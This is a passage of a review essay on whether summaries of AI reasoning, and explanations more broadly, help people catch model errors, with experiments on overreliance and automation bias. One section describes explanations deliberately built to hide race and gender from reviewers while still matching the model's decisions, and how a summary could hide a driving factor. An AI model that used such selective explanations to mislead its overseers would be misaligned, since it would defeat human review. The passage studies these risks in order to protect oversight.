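A sample problem in the paper, which asks the model to evaluate an integral, suggests why summaries might help less than traces. In the trace, the model checks the symmetry rule it uses, then works through the integration line by line. The summary states the rule but replaces the integration with "After performing the necessary calculations", followed by the result. A mistake is most likely in the omitted steps, which a reader of the summary can't check.

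The arguments for and against take a different approach to the same integral. They include a warning that the correct option would be B instead of A if one intermediate result were −1 instead of 1. This gives the reader a specific step to examine, although the model's answer to this problem was right. DeepSeek-V3 had to produce objections to every answer, so the existence of an objection is not evidence that the answer is wrong, and the objection's value depends on whether the reader can check it.

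### What the reader already knows

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the share of answers they judged correctly in each case.

| What participants saw with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
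| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Arguments for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries did worst of the four kinds of explanation for people who thought they might solve the problem. Their false trust was 44.9% with summaries, which was higher than with any other explanation but lower than the 51.0% with the answer alone. The paper concludes that people who are unsure of themselves are especially vulnerable to summaries of the model's reasoning. That is plausible, because someone who half remembers the method may recognize it in the summary and assume that the missing steps are sound. Someone who knows the method well can fill in those steps, and someone who doesn't know it at all won't mistakenly feel that they recognize it.

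But chance could also explain the summary's 10-point deficit against the full trace. Even if each figure came from 100 judgments, the margin of error would be about 14 points, and they must come from fewer, because each group made about 200 judgments across all three levels. The results for people who knew the solution are the least reliable, since figures such as 61.5% and 76.9% would fit 8 and 10 correct judgments out of 13. The breakdown is best treated as a reason to test the effect of familiarity in a larger experiment.

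### Explanations that readers find helpful

After judging each answer, participants reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. The one-sided arguments, which participants found helpful most often, were post-hoc explanations that contained no record of how the model had reached its answers.

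Summary readers accepted 77.3% of answers when they found the summary helpful and 25.0% when they didn't, but their judgments were about equally accurate (57.0% and 58.3% correct). With full traces, participants were right less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they didn't (66.7%). Finding a summary helpful was a poor sign that the answer was right. It is unclear whether finding a summary helpful led participants to accept the answer or the reverse, because they rated helpfulness after deciding, and accepting an answer may have made the summary seem more helpful.

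Ratings of readability have a similar limitation. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning on questions about overlapping events, such as where a man worked while he was also employed at a particular university. Each of four groups of 25 saw one kind of text: DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, or short structured traces produced by a simple set of rules. The raw R1 traces received the lowest average rating for interpretability, 3.39 out of 5, and were rated 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort.

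This supports the usual argument that raw traces are hard to read. However, the interpretability rating covered the text's predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness, and participants couldn't judge faithfulness just by reading. Lay readers also don't always dislike full traces. In the law-school experiment, participants rated the usefulness of GPT-OSS-20B's traces at 78.6 out of 100 and of GPT-5's summaries at 75.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

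### Planted errors and confident language

Researchers can also test readers by planting an error in a sound explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people and 400 everyday moral situations, each a picture with a short description. A model explained step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, contradicting an earlier one or inventing a detail. Each participant read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

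| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | d′ | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Important step removed | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

The d′ values, calculated here from the paper's percentages, compare how often readers reported an error in flawed explanations and in sound ones. By this measure, readers were only about half as good at noticing a missing step as at noticing a contradiction or an invention. This matters because summarizers remove steps. The researchers also smoothed the text around each gap, as a fluent summarizer would. They note that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case not reporting it would not be a failure of attention.

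People in the study had two advantages over most people who read summaries. The researchers asked them directly about errors, and the participants could compare the explanation with the picture and description. A caseworker who reads that two payslips are missing isn't asked about errors, and nothing in the sentence suggests that the reasoning also included a line about the postcode.

When readers missed an error, they trusted the model almost as much as when the explanation was sound (an average of 3.12 compared with 3.23). When they noticed one, their trust averaged 1.99. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, the reader overlooked the gap and rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher, about twice the rate for contradictions and inventions.

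Park and colleagues argue that people often overlook bad reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. Their experiment varied the conclusion separately from the planted errors. When the model's verdict matched the benchmark's label, 31% of readers reported an error in explanations with a missing step, compared with 48% when it didn't match. But false alarms on sound explanations also fell, from 27% to 4%. A conclusion they agreed with made readers less willing to report any error, but it didn't make them worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. Their d′ was about 1.3 when the verdict matched and 0.6 when it didn't.

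Confident language had a similar effect. The researchers reworded explanations to sound hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust was 2.70 for both the neutral and the confident wording, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the change. These percentages seem to include sound explanations, since the average for flawed ones alone would be about 58%, so some of the decline may be fewer false alarms. The result is still a concern for summaries, because models that condense scientific or clinical text often turn tentative statements into definite ones. A summarizer that did the same to AI reasoning would make readers less inclined to question it.

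The layout of an explanation can matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, none of which was a summary of a trace. The formats included plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller problems, and a general template applied to the case. Some solutions contained one planted error.

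| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the faulty step | False alarms on sound solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was much worse than plain steps for finding errors. A provider that chose its summary layout based on what users liked best could therefore make mistakes harder to find. The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence, because 7.7% and 20.8% could be just 2 cases out of 26 and 5 out of 24. Lim and colleagues planted errors in factual questions for only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so the other formats had a different and possibly easier test.

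Participants rarely agreed on which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats. It was lowest for the template, the most elaborate format. More visible structure evidently didn't show people which parts of the reasoning mattered.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

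The evidence on trust is the clearest. In the law-school experiment, a summary raised trust modestly, by 0.22 on a five-point scale (the true rise is probably between 0.07 and 0.37), but did not measurably improve performance. Trust was arguably too high even when readers saw only the answer, since it was already above the middle of the scale for a model that was wrong on half the problems.

There is no good evidence that summaries increase overreliance. Only one of the two experiments measured it directly, and summary readers in that experiment accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. But the margin of error runs from about 17 points fewer to 11 points more, so summaries could be substantially helpful or harmful. Participants also knew they had to judge each answer and would lose money for mistakes. Someone who reads a summary during other work may be less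 careful, particularly if the model is usually right.

Summaries may make people slightly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Discrimination (d′) was 0.23 higher with summaries than with the answer alone, with a margin of error from about −0.27 to 0.73. It was higher still with full traces, but the experiment can't establish whether traces or summaries are better. Even with the most effective displays, people judged only 60.4% of answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. If readers like these were the benefits office's only safeguard, they would miss about half of the model's wrong decisions, with or without a summary.

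## Earlier experiments on explanations and reliance

The experiments on reasoning summaries do not settle whether a summary makes people accept more wrong answers. Researchers have studied the same question for years with other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words, short arguments, simple rules and routes through a maze. Their results apply to reasoning summaries only to the extent that summaries affect readers in the same way.

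### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

In many early studies, people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But the system was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed this gap in accuracy by using questions on which the system was about as accurate as people working alone.

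The experiment had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with help from a system that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the American law-school admission test with help from a system that was right on 65% of them. One group saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer, and for the law-school questions it was an argument of one or two sentences.

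On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when shown the system's answer and its confidence, and 88% when also shown an explanation. Explanations did not significantly change total scores on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, however, explanations raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. Total scores like those of Fernandes and colleagues would not show these opposite effects.

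The law-school explanations most resemble a reasoning summary because they were arguments in plain prose. No automated method could write good explanations at the time, so a researcher condensed them from a preparation book and invented similar arguments for the wrong options. The explanations contained no information about how the system had reached its answer, and they were as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones.

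Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about one, people did 5% better with an explanation than with the confidence figure alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system made its mistakes mostly on book reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed the mistakes and learned to discount the system's advice. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right. A caseworker in the benefits office seldom finds out which refusals were wrong, so she would have less chance to learn to do the same.

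An explanation may have an effect even if it has no content. Eiband and colleagues examined this in 2019 using *placebo explanations*, which look like reasons but convey no information. An example would be "We recommend this on the basis of your data." *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier findings that flawed or meaningless explanations increased trust and reliance.

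Reasoning summaries contain sentences that give no reasons. In the experiment on false trust, the summary of an integral replaced the working with "After performing the necessary calculations". If empty text can raise trust, then the higher trust among summary readers in the law-school experiment doesn't show that they learned anything from the reasons. An experiment could separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of seeing a summary by giving another group a text that looks like a summary but contains no reasons.

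### Explanations that omit the objectionable factor

The closest earlier parallel to a lossy summary is an experiment in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) on bail, where an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The researchers had records of about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 facts about each and a label showing whether the person had fled or committed a new crime.

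They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict this and which it should ignore. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail time and past failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. The model was a short list of if-then rules, so people could read it directly, and its predictions were correct for 83% of defendants outside its training data.

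Next, the researchers wrote three explanations of the model. Each was also a list of if-then rules. A program fitted each list to reproduce the model's decisions, with different restrictions on the facts the rules could use. The share of decisions that an explanation reproduces is its *fidelity*. Fidelity differs from faithfulness because an explanation can reproduce a decision but give the wrong reason for it.

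Finally, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own rules | Included | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
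| Explanation with none of the four | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the welcome facts | Absent | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust rose when the explanation left out race and gender, and the students' written reasons centred on whether those two facts appeared. Having an explanation was not enough to raise trust, because trust was no higher with the explanation that included all four facts than with the model's own rules. Omitting race and gender still raised trust when students were warned that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

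Each group had only about ten students. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still too large to put down to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether adding the welcome facts increased trust further.

An explanation can reproduce nearly all of a model's decisions without including the facts the model used, if it includes other facts that are closely correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every defendant. The model's decision depends on whether x₂ is at least zero, but the explanation gives x₁ as the factor instead. The explanation has perfect fidelity even though it names the wrong factor. Checking it against ordinary cases would never reveal the error, which would appear only in a test that changed x₂ without changing x₁.

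The same thing could happen in the benefits office. If claimants from poorer districts also tend to have missing payslips, a summary that attributes refusals to missing payslips will fit most of them, even when the postcode decided them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tests whether an observer can reproduce the model's prediction. This is therefore a weak check, because the explanation that received 88% trust would pass it 98.2% of the time.

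A summarizer that drops the postcode and adds nothing is like the explanation with none of the four facts. One that replaces the postcode with payslips is like the explanation with only the welcome facts. The second failure is worse because it hides the true reason and gives the caseworker a false one.

The parallel is limited because the students judged a whole model before its use, while a caseworker reads about one decision at a time. The students also answered a question about trust and never accepted or rejected a decision, so the experiment didn't measure reliance. The researchers designed the explanations to mislead, but the students' reaction depended on what the explanations contained, and a summarizer told to leave out personal details could produce similar ones without anyone intending to deceive.

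In a follow-up, six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example about how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tool had an advantage over a conversation with a chatbot because it computed its replies from the model's actual decisions. The language models that Hao and colleagues questioned about their own reasons often gave false ones.

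### The cost of checking an answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations encourage overreliance depends on how much work they save someone who wants to check the answer. A person can accept the answer, solve the problem alone, or check the answer with the explanation's help. If checking takes as much effort as solving, many people will just accept the answer. Explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than solving.

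The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The largest mazes took a lot of work to solve alone, but following the highlighted path was still fairly easy.

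The second study added 170 people who saw the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). The directions contained every step, but a reader had to trace them through the maze. The directions did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

In the third study, 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is tiny, but the result supports the idea that people reject a wrong answer when the mistake is obvious. The fourth study, with 114 people, varied the reward for each correct maze, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions for 50 cents than for one cent. In the last study, 76 people chose between working with and without explanations for different rewards. They gave up more of their reward for a highlighted path than for written directions.

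The account can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one in ten of the benefits office's decisions is wrong, and catching a wrong one saves an hour of work on an appeal. A caseworker who sees every step of the income calculation needs three minutes to check it and catches 80% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, which is more than the three minutes it takes, so it is worth doing.

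Now suppose a summary replaces the calculation with "the claimant's income exceeds the limit". To check this, the caseworker has to redo the calculation from the file, which takes 15 minutes. Even if she caught every error, this would save her only six minutes on average. Reading the summary takes half a minute, but if that exposes only one error in twenty, it saves her 18 seconds on average. She therefore spends the least time if she accepts the decision without reading anything.

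A summary that removes the checkable steps therefore makes the text easier to read but the answer harder to check. The equivalent in the maze would be a note that the route goes round the north side to exit C. It is shorter and easier to understand than the list of directions, but it doesn't show whether the route crosses a wall. On this account, such a summary should reduce overreliance no more than the answer alone would. The same could be true of a full trace, since steps buried in 20,000 words are also hard to check. A summary that keeps the steps, like the three divisions in Anthropic's greatest common divisor example, should reduce overreliance more than either.

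Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their explanations were complete and accurate by design, and they list incomplete explanations as a subject for future work. The small effects of summaries in the two later experiments are consistent with the prediction, but also with several other accounts.

The account also doesn't fully explain one of the results from Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and that the law-school arguments were too hard to check. That would explain why explanations didn't help people catch errors, but not why people did worse with them when the system was wrong. The explanations must also have had some persuasive effect, and the maze studies were designed to exclude such effects. The researchers always called the system "the AI", described its answers as suggestions,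 and gave no feedback on them in the main test. A provider's product presents its answers with fewer precautions.

A path through a maze proves or disproves the answer, however the system found it. The simulated AI had no reasoning for an explanation to represent faithfully. Most decisions where a summary might hide a driving factor, such as choosing between two suppliers' bids, can't be proved right or wrong this way.

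### Length, wording and contradictions

Explanations from language models are usually fluent paragraphs, and readers react to their length as well as their content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers to either multiple-choice questions from academic subjects or short trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The models wrote their explanations post hoc, after choosing their answers.

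In the first experiment, 122 people saw ordinary explanations. The researchers measured discrimination by the chance that a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50, and people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey to readers.

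In the second experiment, 179 people saw nine versions of the explanations, which varied in wording (unsure, somewhat sure or sure) and length (long, short or just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]"). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, which is about the length of the reasoning summary in OpenAI's guide. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

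Wording was more useful. Steyvers and colleagues picked out the responses in which the model's wording happened to match its internal probability, so that it sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong. With these responses, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. But their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most had no specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them which one was right. Steyvers and colleagues also selected these responses afterwards rather than running a new experiment with matched wording.

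A reasoning summary adds text beside the answer, and the extra length alone may increase the reader's confidence. If the summary also drops the trace's hedges, it removes the words that would have helped the reader most.

Kim and colleagues measured what people accepted as well as what they believed. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last column gives d′, calculated here from the acceptance rates.

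| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Two of the values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so a false answer often looked more plausible than the true one. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in the results on beer reviews. The rise for wrong answers was 4.6 points without sources, which could be chance, and 8.7 points with sources, which probably isn't. Sources without explanations raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

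But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people are also more likely to open one.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. They accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. In the example about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the three questions themselves.

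Summarizing can remove this signal. A summary that simply reported 198 items would hide the break in the trace that stopped counting at 93.

Readers also tend to treat explanations as records of how the model reached its answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine treated its explanations as at least partly faithful. Those explanations were part of ordinary answers, and people have more reason to make the same assumption when a product labels text as the model's thinking.

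### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think: requiring them to ask for the AI's suggestion, and making them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

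With ordinary explanations, people followed 64% of the AI's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. Across the three designs, they followed 48%. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people commit to an answer first over a simple delay. For the whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, the rate fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

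Even with these designs, the AI's mistakes lowered people's accuracy. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time without any AI, 8% with ordinary explanations and 27% with the new designs. Accuracy over all the questions was about the same with the new designs as with ordinary explanations (57% compared with 56%), so people must have done slightly worse with the new designs when the AI was right.

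People also rated the new designs as more complex, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them on the whole decision. In the benefits office, committing first would mean a caseworker assesses every claim before seeing the model's decision, so she would notice when the model refused a claim she would have approved. But this takes the time the office bought the model to save, and it can't restore a postcode missing from the summary.

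An office could reduce the burden by interrupting people only some of the time. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), for example, users saw counterarguments or had to pause only when they had reported high trust in the AI.

Another remedy is to link each claim to its evidence, so that checking takes less effort. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the source papers. It also lists relevant claims in the papers that are missing from the answer, which is the kind of information a reader of a lossy summary lacks.

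The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. In each of two tasks, participants had about 20 minutes to edit a 300-word text that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface that showed the source passage behind a sentence for the other.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
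| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability, on the researchers' scale | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Reliance here is the share of the model's text that a participant left unchanged, so a score of 1 means no edits. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they did not edit more. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more also relied on it more (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail trust and reliance were almost uncorrelated (0.06).

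More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen. These comments fit the view that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort, because the links showed people where to look but still left them with a lot to read and rewrite.

The measure of reliance is also crude. It counts edits without accounting for whether any were needed, so a person who checked a sound paragraph and left it alone would score the same as one who never read it. The experiment had only 26 participants, who varied widely in how much they edited, so it could have missed a modest change.

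The links depend on a model too. The method that extracts the claims recovered 62% of the reference claims in one test dataset and 88% in another, so a list of omissions can also be incomplete. A similar interface for reasoning summaries would need access to the trace, as ReTrace has, and could list only what was in the trace but missing from the summary.

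## Studies of automation bias among professionals

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were lay people or students, and they faced little consequence for mistakes. The benefits office's caseworkers are trained, experienced and accountable for their decisions, so they might be harder to mislead. Researchers have tested this idea since the 1990s, first in aviation and later mainly in medicine.

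### Errors of commission and omission

An *error of commission* is following wrong advice from an automated aid. An *error of omission* is missing something because the aid didn't flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that traces both errors to automation bias.

Suppose a model refuses a sound claim for housing support because of the claimant's postcode. A caseworker who signs the refusal commits an error of commission, possibly because of an earlier error of omission. The summary mentions only two missing payslips, so she checks for them, finds them missing, and never asks whether the postcode played a part. In practice, a summary works as a list of things to check, so if it leaves out a factor, even a conscientious reader may spend all her effort on the wrong item.

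### Simulated flights

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it. The participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots. On a simplified flight simulator, they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

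| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. People gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If people had kept reacting the same way, an aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have been worse than no aid.

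On average, participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, yet they followed its wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time. Here too, a trust questionnaire would have been a poor guide to reliance. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

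In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second group was told that they must. A third group learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Only the lesson about the two kinds of error made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions. Those who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. No intervention, including a second person at the controls, reduced errors of omission. A notice that a reasoning summary may contain mistakes resembles the "Verify" prompt, which had no measurable effect.

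Professional pilots also make these errors. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reports an omission rate of 55% for pilots in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Reviewers disagree about the pilots' commission rate, which Goddard gives as 0% and Parasuraman and Manzey, in a broad 2010 review, give as 100%. The omission figure is therefore safer to use. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners.

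### Clinicians and older decision aids

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields, and Goddard's thesis gives the details. Four of the studies compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with clinicians who received none. Three of the four concerned electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and one concerned medication orders.

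Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice (54%) and in 172 of 407 cases without it (42%). After weighting the four studies, Goddard estimates that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a margin of error from 11% to 44%. Many of the clinicians who agreed with a wrong computer reading would therefore have made the same mistake alone. A study that counts how often people accept wrong advice, but has no comparison group, overstates automation bias.

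Four other studies avoided this problem by recording clinicians' answers before and after they consulted an aid. Clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of these studies, 7% of answers changed from right to wrong, but the overall share of right answers still rose from 29% to 50%.

These errors also affect patients' treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

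Goddard's review also examined what makes people more or less prone to the bias. Inexperienced users were generally more likely to follow wrong advice, but they also gained the most from correct advice. Heavy workloads and time pressure tended to increase reliance, which is a concern for an office that buys a model to clear a backlog. In one study, however, harder trials seemed to make people inspect the data more closely.

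Studies of accountability also have mixed results. In two of the studies Goddard reviewed, people who were made accountable for their decisions were more vigilant and made fewer errors. In another, accountability imposed by the researchers made no difference, but participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, adds that the benefit in flight simulations came from responsibility for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions. A caseworker held accountable for the number of claims closed per day would not have that kind of responsibility. Naming her as the responsible official may also have little effect if she regards the model's decision as someone else's work.

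### A biased model with its bias on display

Professionals might catch the model's mistake if they could see the factor behind it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

Each clinician reviewed the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed the first two patients alone, the next six with predictions from an AI model, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

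Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The study gave 226 randomly chosen clinicians an explanation with each prediction, and the other 231 received none. Each explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas with the most influence on the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

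| Change from 73% accuracy without AI, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost with the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. These were errors of commission, made while the evidence against the advice was on the screen. Sarah Jabbour told the outlet that the researchers considered the heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice something was wrong.

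The result should seriously worry anyone who expects transparency to be enough. But a heatmap conveys much less than a sentence. To understand this one, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, work out that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of disease. Jabbour herself points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. With a reasoning summary, a clinician could simply read that the model rated pneumonia as likely because the patient was over 80.

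Readers might react more strongly to a bad factor stated in words. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment mostly rejected a model when its written rules mentioned race and gender, but they already considered those factors unacceptable. A doctor or caseworker might find an improper use of age or postcode reasonable, because age is a real risk factor for pneumonia and rents differ between districts. Jabbour's result shows that professionals can miss a visible bad factor, but it doesn't show how often they would accept one that a summary states plainly.

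The experiment was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average, so clinicians at a bedside might behave differently. Heatmaps also did little in another study, which examined their general benefit, not biased advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

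### What radiologists miss when the aid is silent

A mammography study published in July 2026 provides direct evidence on errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen and colleagues had ten specialists read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with the tool.

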